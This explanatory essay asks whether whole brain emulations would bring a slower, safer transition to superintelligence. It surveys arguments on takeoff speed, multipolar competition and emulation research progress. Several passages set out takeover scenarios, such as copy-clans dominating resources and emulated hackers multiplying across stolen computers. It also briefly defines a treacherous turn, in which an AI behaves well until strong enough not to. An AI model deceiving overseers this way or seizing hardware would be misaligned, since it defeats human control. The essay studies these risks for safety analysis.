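# Brain emulations, their human-level start, and the speed of the transition to superintelligence

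## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and what takeoff means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its components and their connections, and run the model on sufficiently powerful hardware. A good enough copy would behave much like the original person. People informally call the process "uploading", and some writers shorten "emulation" to "em".

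Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. The idea still interests economists and people who study the future of AI, because it is one way machines could reach human intelligence, and the only one in which the first such machine would be a copy of a human mind. Some writers infer from this that the transition to superintelligence would be slower and steadier with emulations than with AI built from scratch. Judging that inference requires being clear about what an emulation copies and what "slower" means.

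### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), gives the standard definitions of simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if its outputs match within some tolerance when both start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the copy's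 errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

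### The three technologies

Emulation needs scanning, modelling and computing power. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a scan in which technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. This destroys the brain. Most participants at the Oxford workshop thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.

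Modelling turns the images into something a computer can run. Software traces each neuron, finds its synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) and identifies its cell type. Modellers then give each component a mathematical description of how components of that type respond to signals. Finally, the emulation needs a computer with enough memory and processing power to run the whole model, as well as a simulated body and an environment.

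Zanichelli and colleagues add a fourth task, recording the activity of living brains. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but neuroscientists cannot yet infer much of the neurons' behaviour from it. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells. Whole-brain models exist so far only for small animals such as the fruit fly.

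### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

Emulation is an unusual route to machine intelligence because its builders might need to understand so little about how the brain works. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, they need a database of low-level facts about one brain and the local update rules for how its parts change from moment to moment. An emulation could not learn without the rules for how synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, so those must be included. The builders do not need to know why a given patch of cortex has the layout it has, or how billions of neurons produce a thought. For example, if the brain ties together the features of an object by making groups of neurons oscillate in step, a model with accurate neurons and connections will produce those oscillations even if its builders don't know the theory.

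Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the hypothesis has limits. Builders need some theory to tell which data matter, and some knowledge of higher-level brain function to test the result. The approach also depends on scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the finer workings can be summarized without loss. A computer has such a level because its logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire, but a turbulent fluid does not. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. Most workshop participants placed the brain's level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of a single neuron. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still counted the question of which biological details matter among the field's central open problems.

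If the hypothesis is right, a team could have a working emulation of a human mind without being able to explain how it works. Not needing an explanation would make human-level intelligence easier to reach, but lacking one would make it much harder to improve the emulation beyond that level.

### De novo and neuromorphic AI

De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch. Today's language models are the leading example. Their developers start with a network with random settings and adjust it until it performs well. Human writing shapes these models heavily, but developers don't copy a brain to make them.

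Neuromorphic AI falls between brain emulation and AI built from scratch. Bostrom uses the term for systems with elements "cribbed from biology" that are not biologically realistic as a whole. For example, a company might study scans of cortex, work out a learning rule from them and build the rule into a machine of its own design, without copying any person's brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), says the difference lies in how closely the builders copy the brain. Very close copying gives an emulation, while borrowing a few insights may give a mind quite unlike a human one.

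The line between brain emulation and other kinds of AI is blurry in practice, and a society that set out to build emulations could easily end up with something else. Bostrom thinks emulation requires very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". However, he expects the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI first, and then crude methods to yield a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone manages a faithful copy.

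### Takeoff, and three meanings of "slow"

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to machine intelligence far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts describes it more loosely, as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. People also use "slow" takeoff to mean at least three different things.

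The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In his book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He counts the time from the first roughly human-level system to a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The AI safety textbook from the French organisation CeSIA uses "slow" for improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

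Others mean that progress is continuous, without jumps. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* traces this sense to the researcher Katja Grace, who measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If scores on some test have been rising by two points a year and a new system gains twenty at once, the jump is worth ten years. A continuous takeoff can be short or long. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than one with jumps, because moderately capable AI would already have been speeding up AI research along the way.

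The remaining sense of takeoff is its height, or how far the first systems exceed humans when they arrive. A faithful emulation would be no smarter than the person whose brain it copies, while the starting ability of an AI built from scratch isn't tied to any person's.

One of these senses can apply without the others. Suppose a laboratory switches on the first good emulation after years of attempts that produced only noise. Its arrival is a jump, but the new mind is no more capable than the person it copies, and the jump doesn't settle whether superintelligence follows in two years or two centuries. Without further qualification, "fast" and "slow" are best kept for calendar time, since that is what governments and engineers would have to work with.

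### Christiano's test and Bostrom's formula

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that avoids measuring intelligence altogether. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes with no such four-year doubling before it, takeoff is fast. (If output never doubles within a year, there has been no takeoff in this sense.)

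Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. In the slow version, people would at least live through some years of very rapid growth before the extreme kind.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a weakness in this test. AI could improve steadily for years while making up too small a share of the economy to move the total. World output would then rise late and suddenly, and the takeoff would count as fast even though the technology had never jumped. The labels can also be misleading when applied to emulation. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book on a society of emulations, doubts that any one project would leap ahead of the rest of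 the world, so people have classed his view as "slow" takeoff. Yet he also argues that an emulation economy could double within months.

Bostrom's own tool for thinking about speed is a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power, O, is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance, R, is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, human researchers supply nearly all of O. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. If O then grows in proportion to intelligence (O = cI) while R stays fixed, dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence grows exponentially with a doubling time of (R/c) × ln 2. If R also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If R falls instead, growth is faster than exponential.

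The formula is a weak forecasting tool because intelligence has no agreed unit and, as *Superintelligence 6* points out, the equation is true by definition. It is more useful for sorting arguments, since any claim about the speed of takeoff has to be a claim about effort, recalcitrance, or both. For emulation, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to drop once the first human-level copy runs, because the work shifts from scanning tissue to editing software, and to rise again as the easy gains run out. *Superintelligence 6* doubts his wider case for a fast takeoff, chiefly the claim that a human-level system would soon be driving its own improvement.

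### What "human level" leaves open

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field that matters, and he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds of ordinary quality that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human and, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is "at least as fast" as a typical human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of notes on the book, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones.

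The phrase "human level" is ambiguous because the same three dimensions apply to it. How much thinking a group of machines does depends on the quality of each mind, its running speed and the number of copies. Emulation fixes only the quality at human level. If N copies run at s times human speed, they do at most N × s person-years of thinking per calendar year. For example, 1,000 copies at ten times human speed could do up to 10,000 person-years of thinking in a year, even if none of them is cleverer than the person who was scanned.

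The words "up to" are needed because many tasks do not divide neatly and team members spend time keeping one another informed. The table covers a project that would take one person ten years, assuming that a fifth of the work must be done in strict sequence and the rest divides perfectly among the copies. It leaves out time spent communicating or waiting for the outside world.

| Copies | Speed | Person-years of thinking per calendar year | Time to finish the project |
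|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | human | 1 | 10 years |
| 1 | 10 times human | 10 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | human | 1,000 | about 2 years |
| 1,000 | 10 times human | 10,000 | about 73 days |

On this project one fast mind beats a thousand ordinary ones, although the thousand do a hundred times as much thinking. *Superintelligence 5* says more generally that a speed intelligence could usually do whatever an equally powerful collective can do, at least as well. Large numbers of minds help most where the work splits into independent pieces.

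The same ambiguity applies to AI built from scratch. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader observed that a machine that reached human quality only after it had superhuman speed and memory would surpass any human from its first day. An emulation's quality might also not stay at the human level. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so enough fast or numerous emulations of human quality might work out how to build a better mind. The number and speed of the copies would initially depend on the hardware overhang, which is the computing power that already exists beyond what the first emulation needs.

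## The argument that a human-level start makes for a slower and safer transition

The best-known version of the argument is in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether people should want emulations to come before AI built from scratch. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter, Bostrom considers three possible benefits and raises doubts about all of them: people would understand the performance of emulations better than that of an unfamiliar machine, emulations would inherit human values, and they might produce a slower takeoff.

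Other writers are more confident that the transition would be slower. In a message to a futurist mailing list titled *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) argued that emulations "force a softer takeoff" than AI built from scratch would. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) accepted that an emulation could improve its own code, but thought it "quite unlikely" that the resulting takeoff would be anywhere near as fast.

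### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning has five premises and two conclusions.

1. The first emulation will think about as well as the person whose brain it copies. This follows from what a faithful emulation is, and all of these writers accept it.
2. Emulations will at first gain in speed and number, while their quality improves slowly, because the brain is messy and hard to upgrade. Sandberg and Eth both hold this. Bostrom suggests more cautiously that emulations might not be much better than humans in quality.
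3. Emulations will need so much computing power that few can run at first. Bostrom offers this as a possibility, and Sandberg also counts the cost of running a brain model as a brake on takeoff.
4. AI built from scratch has neither limit, so it could arrive well above human level or pass through it quickly. Eth and Sandberg both take this possibility seriously.
5. Therefore, the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence will take longer if it begins with emulation.
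6. A longer passage makes a good outcome more likely, because people have more time to notice problems and correct them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend this for machine intelligence of any kind.
7. Therefore, other things being equal, the world is safer if emulations come first. Eth accepts this conclusion and Bostrom leans against it.

The argument would fail if emulation did not slow the transition, or if it slowed the transition without making it safer.

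### Bostrom's two reasons for a slower takeoff

Bostrom gives two reasons why emulations might slow takeoff, and treats neither as certain. One is that emulations might be inefficient, because a model that tracks every synapse probably uses far more computing power than a program designed to do the same thinking. The hardware overhang would then be smaller when the first emulation worked. Suppose a project's computers could initially run a thousand copies of an efficient human-level AI but only two emulations. If its computing power doubled every two years and nothing else changed, the project would need 18 years to run about a thousand emulations.

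This example is weak because it assumes that nothing else changes. Inefficient software leaves room for improvement, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run two thousand emulations instead of two. Inefficiency therefore slows takeoff only until someone works out which details the model can leave out.

Bostrom's other reason is that emulations would be more numerous and faster than humans but not much better in quality. This reason depends on the hardware one, because under Bostrom's own definitions, enough human-quality minds running fast enough already amount to a superintelligence. A limit on quality therefore slows the transition only while speed and numbers stay modest. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues, less reassuringly, that if emulations can both run fast and copy themselves, "even a single uploaded brain could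 turn into a vast population", and humanity would probably fail to keep up. Grace doubts that an emulation transition would be slower, since there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress when emulations first work.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, explains Bostrom's point differently. In its account, emulation is a brute-force method that needs huge investments in scanning and recording equipment, so people could forecast its arrival and prepare, whereas a new scientific insight might speed up other kinds of AI without warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that emulation's milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, are clearer than the ambiguous benchmarks people use to track AI.

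These are real advantages, but they apply to the years before the first human-level emulation, and takeoff begins only once it exists. A government might see emulation coming for 20 years and then have a month to deal with its consequences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also notes that the forecast could be wrong, because coarse simulations might help researchers build the next, better generation sooner than anyone expected.

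### Sandberg's softer takeoff

Sandberg's message was a reply to Richard Loosemore, another member of the mailing list, who held that designers could control an AI's motives but that nobody could control an uploaded human's. Sandberg thought the designers would struggle, because they would have to predict which motives are safe and implement them correctly despite competition from rivals and the usual programming mistakes. If the resulting AI improved itself faster than society could react, it would probably have no equal, and its goals would direct most of the future.

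An emulation would have human motives, which Sandberg calls "messy and unreliable" but fairly well known. Its intelligence would also improve slowly, so no single emulation would probably become much more intelligent than the others. The laws, police forces and markets that keep unreliable people working together could then do the same for emulations. Sandberg writes that people have long experience of building complex societies "out of unfriendly humans".

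This picture assumes many independent emulations, and Sandberg admits two exceptions. One person might make a massive number of copies, or copies might form "copy-clan superorganisms", groups that act together as a single agent. He plays down the danger from clans, arguing that this too would be "a human-derived soft takeoff". But a million copies with one aim could still dominate resources in the way his argument is supposed to rule out. Their human origin is some evidence about their values, but it doesn't show that courts or markets could restrain them.

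Sandberg says that upgrading emulated minds would be slow "relative to the societal timescales of at least the emulation society", which means slow in subjective time. Suppose the upgrade takes 20 years of research as the emulated researchers experience it, and the research consists entirely of thinking and simulated experiments. At human speed it also takes 20 calendar years, which Bostrom would call a slow takeoff. At ten times human speed it takes two years, a moderate takeoff, and at a thousand times human speed it takes about a week, a fast takeoff. Sandberg's claim therefore supports a slow takeoff in calendar time only if emulations run at close to human speed.

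### "Just more of the same but faster"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to improve itself very rapidly, came close to endorsing the human-level argument in 2008. He was responding to Hanson's description of an economy of emulations, in a blog debate that the two later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky's initial reaction was that emulations are people in silicon instead of carbon, so Hanson's scenario was "just more of the same but faster" rather than an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in a mind helps it make the next.

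Yudkowsky withdrew much of this in the next paragraph. Hanson had predicted that engineers would quickly find ways to run emulations several orders of magnitude more efficiently. Yudkowsky replied that any technology able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them smarter. If so, Bostrom's two reasons could fail together, since the knowledge that lets engineers run emulations more efficiently would also let them raise the emulations' quality.

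Hanson answered that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far too detailed. Engineers could remove much of the unnecessary detail by trial and error, for instance by leaving out some of the chemistry and checking whether the emulation still behaved normally. Doing so would give them little help with designing a better brain. Hanson's answer therefore keeps the limit on quality, but it also means that the limit on numbers might not last long.

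### Why AI built from scratch might move faster

The argument also depends on AI built from scratch behaving differently from emulations. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon gave four reasons to expect AI to bring rapid change. Once someone has written a human-level program, it could spread at once across all the hardware that had accumulated by then. It could also move to faster machines, and copies of it could coordinate more easily than people do. Finally, an AI as good at AI research as its makers could work on itself and move "rapidly outside the human scale".

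Copying, faster hardware and easy coordination are just as available to emulations. Of Salamon's four reasons, only self-improvement separates the two technologies, and only by degree. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part disturbs others. But she adds that evolution improved brains by trying variations. Engineers could do the same and immediately copy any version that worked.

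Eth puts more weight on where each technology starts. When he wrote, the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none had taken it over, so he argues that one more, in the form of an emulation, is unlikely to do so. The first AI built from scratch, however, might be "vastly more capable than the smartest humans". Eth also expects the brain's architecture to limit emulations to a lower level of capability and to make each improvement harder.

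Eth's comparison is convincing for a single emulation running at human speed, but less convincing once the emulation can copy itself, because none of those seven billion people could make a million like-minded copies of themselves.

It is also uncertain whether AI built from scratch would have a hard takeoff. In the message that defended emulation, Sandberg wrote that he thought soft takeoffs were much more likely than hard ones in general, but that nobody had a good theory for judging the odds. If AI built from scratch would also have a soft takeoff, emulation offers much less of an advantage.

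### What extra time buys

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued for slow takeoffs in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Bostrom and Sandberg also worked. They count a takeoff as fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. They see two main benefits in a slow takeoff.

First, a slow takeoff would give AI safety researchers time to study the actual problem. Those who work long in advance don't know what form the eventual systems will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that having this time could make the researchers' work several times more valuable.

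They think wider attention matters even more. Once the danger looked imminent, public support for dealing with it might match or exceed support for action on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then grow, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. More of that work could also be done in sequence, with each result building on earlier ones, which matters for problems that a larger team can't solve any sooner.

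*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records similar reasoning among people who are optimistic about AI. They expect developers to learn more and add safeguards at each stage, while society has time to observe and debate the early signs.

Eth suggests that correction might be especially easy with emulations. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so a minor error in the copy might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists also have some experience of recognising antisocial tendencies in people, and could screen emulations for them. If a dangerous emulation got through, it would struggle to improve itself quickly, so people would have a chance to stop it.

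*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical assessment from 2026, gives much more weight to the risk that a flawed copy would be harmful. It points out that common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, and that an inaccurate emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane". It also questions whether even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and argues that people can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation.

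The research benefit is also weaker for emulation than for machine intelligence in general. Time spent with early systems helps most if they resemble the later, more dangerous ones. Several decades with emulations would teach people a great deal about emulated humans, but much of that knowledge might not carry over if the eventual superintelligence were a program of a completely different design.

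### What extra time costs

A slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up. Bostrom therefore expects it to raise the chance of a multipolar outcome, in which several powers hold advanced machine intelligence and none can control the rest. The alternative is a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. Bostrom accepts that a slower takeoff may lead to better control, but he considers the greater chance of a multipolar outcome a serious drawback.

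The worry about many powers is that competition would decide what kinds of minds survive. Salamon, citing an earlier essay by Bostrom, describes a world in which engineers could build job skills without the other traits that normally accompany them in people. Employers who left out unprofitable traits would undercut those who kept them. Competition could then produce a world without friendship or leisure even if nobody chose it. Sandberg also warned that soft takeoffs carry their own existential risks, including conflict between groups, though he thought they left more room to manoeuvre.

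Cotton-Barratt and Ord are undecided about whether a multipolar world would be better overall. In the short term, it would preserve something closer to the existing balance of power. It would also be less vulnerable to the failure of any one system, including a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. They disagree with Bostrom about which is more likely to end badly, one power with the wrong goals or many powers whose rivalry leaves nobody in charge. A slower transition reduces the danger from a single power but may well increase the danger from rivalry.

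*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) goes further and argues that a fast takeoff could be less disruptive than a slow one. Takeoff speed is how quickly the machines' intelligence changes, not how quickly the world around people changes. A highly intelligent system with good values would act with more knowledge and skill than a moderately intelligent one, so it might manage the change more smoothly. The argument depends on the designers having got the system's values right at the start. The main reason for wanting a slow takeoff is that they may not have, so the argument gives little reassurance to anyone with that concern.

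*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) notes that creating a self-improving AI earlier could make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design the system safely. This tradeoff may be more favorable for emulation than for AI built from scratch. Eth thinks a correctly built emulation would generally be safe even without much prior safety research, so having less time for that research would matter less.

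### Conflict and insecure computers

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from emulation probably depends on the order in which the preceding research happens. Broadly, they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer because the initial population of emulations would be larger. This might make it harder for one person's copies to dominate, although they say the benefit varies a lot between scenarios.

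Eckersley and Sandberg's most distinctive point is that the safety of emulation depends on computer security, because whoever controls a computer controls the emulations running on it. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

A thief who breaks into a data centre today gets data and computing power. In a world with emulations, the thief could use that computing power to run thousands of skilled workers, or could capture and copy someone else's emulations. A group with one emulated hacker could run another copy on each stolen machine, and each copy could help steal the next. Only the amount of hardware the group could seize would then limit the number of copies, so even expensive emulations of ordinary ability could multiply quickly.

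Eckersley and Sandberg's view of open research also depends on security. If people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, openness would make the technology safer. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because more attackers would have something worth running on stolen machines. Because they found some reasons to expect adequate security, Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured developing emulation through open science and free, open-source software.

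Conflict could begin without any theft. In the 2008 debate, Shulman argued that a state with a large lead in emulation would be tempted to disarm its rivals, since it would now gain little from trading with people whose work had lost its value. Hanson thought this paranoid and compared emulation to any other technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs. They were arguing about minds no better than human ones, so a human-level start doesn't settle whether the transition would be peaceful.

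### A second transition

Even a safe emulation era might not last. Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. The world would then go through a second transition, from emulations to AI built from scratch. This is Bostrom's main reason for doubting that emulation should come first. He thinks emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but isn't sure that it reduces the total risk of both transitions. If AI built from scratch came first, there might be only one dangerous transition.

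Bostrom does think emulations would help with the second transition in some ways. It should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI arrived. The AI would also probably be easier to control if its overseers were closer to it in ability. Eth finds these advantages decisive. He agrees that the second transition would be more dangerous, but expects emulations of able and ethical people to handle it better than biological humans could. He recognises that a competitive economy might select emulations for profitability instead, and might push firms to neglect safeguards.

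Salamon illustrates the advantage with a lead in an arms race. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival when it develops emulation, and has enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed. The researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the rival caught up, compared with four if the hardware allowed only human speed.

Salamon's benefit requires emulations to run very fast, while Bostrom's and Sandberg's reasons for a gradual transition are strongest when emulations are slow, scarce and expensive. The two benefits therefore don't simply add up. People could still get some of both if a cautious project kept its fast emulations under control while the rest of the world changed slowly.

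Another danger is that emulation research could spill over into neuromorphic AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that partial ones would give AI developers useful brain algorithms long before anyone finished a complete copy. Eth supports part of this worry by ranking neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the technologies, since it is messier than AI built from scratch and lacks the human values of an emulation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to question that ranking. They value a slow takeoff so highly that they think people should perhaps prefer opaque, brain-like designs, which may be less able to improve themselves quickly.

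We may not be able to choose whether emulations or human-level AI comes first. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports the view that emulations, if anyone ever makes them, will probably arrive in the distant future or after human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* agrees, and estimates that even with superintelligent help the first human emulation would probably take about a year or more. If so, the transition the argument describes is unlikely to happen, though the argument still matters for deciding whether to speed up emulation or slow down AI.

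### The conditions the argument needs

The case for a slower and safer transition is strong only if all or nearly all of these conditions hold:

- Emulations arrive gradually, with enough animal, partial or impaired versions beforehand that people see what is coming.
- Each emulation needs so much hardware that few can run at first, and cheaper software doesn't quickly change this.
- Emulations run close enough to human speed that decades of their work don't fit into a few days.
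- Copying the ablest people doesn't produce a workforce that outclasses every existing institution, or a clan that acts as a single power.
- Engineers can't quickly raise the quality of an emulated mind that they don't understand.
- Emulated engineers run into harder problems at least as fast as they gain in ability and numbers.
- An economy of copyable workers grows slowly enough for governments and courts to keep up.
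- AI built from scratch really does leap past human ability, because otherwise a human-level start gives emulation little advantage.

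## Animal, partial and impaired emulations: how gradual the arrival would be

People would have time to adjust to emulated humans if simpler emulations came first. The expected order is a worm, then a fly or a young fish, then a mouse, then a human emulation with some serious impairment, and finally one that thinks as well as the person it copies. Each step would be a sign that the next was closer. But the economy might not change until the last step, because an emulated mouse could not do a person's job.

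### How far researchers have got

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with some from *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the physician who led their project.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete since 1986 | basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | scanned, proofreading unfinished | basic whole-brain models |
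| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre out of roughly 450 | regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre out of more than a million | a crude full-size run with guessed wiring |

Nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm C. elegans, forty years after biologists published its wiring diagram. BAAIWorm, the most advanced attempt, joins a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's basic locomotion. Its synapse strengths are fixed, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm.

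Sceptics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation will not work, but Schons replies that the problem is the difficulty of recording a living worm. The best recordings cover about half the neurons when researchers hold the animal still, and less than a third when it crawls, because it twists into shapes that no current software can track. Larger animals can be easier to study, and Schons thinks the first well-tested emulation of a whole small brain will most likely be of a zebrafish. Emulations may therefore not arrive in order of brain size. The worm does show that a complete wiring diagram can exist for decades before anyone turns it into a working emulation.

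Progress with flies has been faster. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from a complete map of a fly's brain in 2024. The map gives the number of synapses, A_ij, that run from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus sign if they excite the receiving neuron and a minus sign if they inhibit it. The team set the strength of each connection to

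w_ij = c × A_ij

where c is a single number for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. Every simulated neuron added up its inputs until they reached a threshold and then fired, and all the neurons had the same threshold and delays.

When the team fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, which is striking for such a crude model. But Schons notes that the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and that the model did not fly, learn or socialise.

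In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly and was made with the Janelia Research Campus and other collaborators. It includes more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems had already shown a replica of a fly brain walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this simulated fly cannot form memories.

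Hobbyists soon posted videos in which the new fly map seemed to play video games, and some viewers worried that people were torturing an uploaded fly. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not carry signals from the senses through the brain to movement. One hobbyist said their demonstration had learned a single piece of music and failed on others. Early signs of emulation are thus easy to misread, and people who have seen several false uploads may pay less attention to a real one.

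### Forecasts for the mouse and the human

Schons thinks researchers could emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

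Even the human figure assumes that prices keep falling. Extrapolating from the mouse at today's equipment prices, Schons estimates that the wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion for the first human brain.

On these dates, people would have roughly a decade or more between a mouse emulation and a human one, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Schons also doubts that AI will shorten the wait as much as optimists expect, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

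Forecasts in this field can change quickly, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, in addition to the cost of imaging. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Three advances account for the difference: a gel that swells the tissue until ordinary microscopes can read it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. A government that had planned around the 2023 estimate would have 12 fewer years to prepare than it expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so an influx of money and talent could change the timeline again.

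Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. This weakens the idea that the first emulation will think about as well as some particular person. A generic emulation would have nobody's education or work experience. It would be useful only if it could learn, and current models leave out learning.

### Update rules

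Modellers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over a few milliseconds. They know much less about the update rules, which govern how those responses change with experience. If w_ij is the strength of a connection, an update rule adds a small change at each moment:

w_ij(t + 1) = w_ij(t) + U_ij(t)

U_ij depends on the recent activity of the two neurons and on the chemistry around them. In BAAIWorm and the 2024 fly simulation, U_ij is always zero.

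Synapses change on several timescales. A burst of activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse for about a second, other changes last for hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes are harder to model because they involve gene activity and protein production. They are also hard to observe, because the microscopes that resolve every synapse need dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to check the same synapse a day later and see how the animal's experience changed it.

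Suppose a team makes an otherwise perfect copy of an accountant's brain but leaves out the update rules. The copy might follow a conversation for a few minutes, because its neurons' ongoing activity would hold some information. It would not remember a client from that morning, and it could never learn a new tax rule.

Language models are very useful even though their connection strengths are also fixed, but they can draw on a long record of text while they work. A frozen emulation would have to keep rereading its own notes. Its owner could restart it from the same state for each short task, so it might do well at jobs that take a few minutes. It still couldn't form lasting memories, which nearly every working person relies on, so it would fall short of human level.

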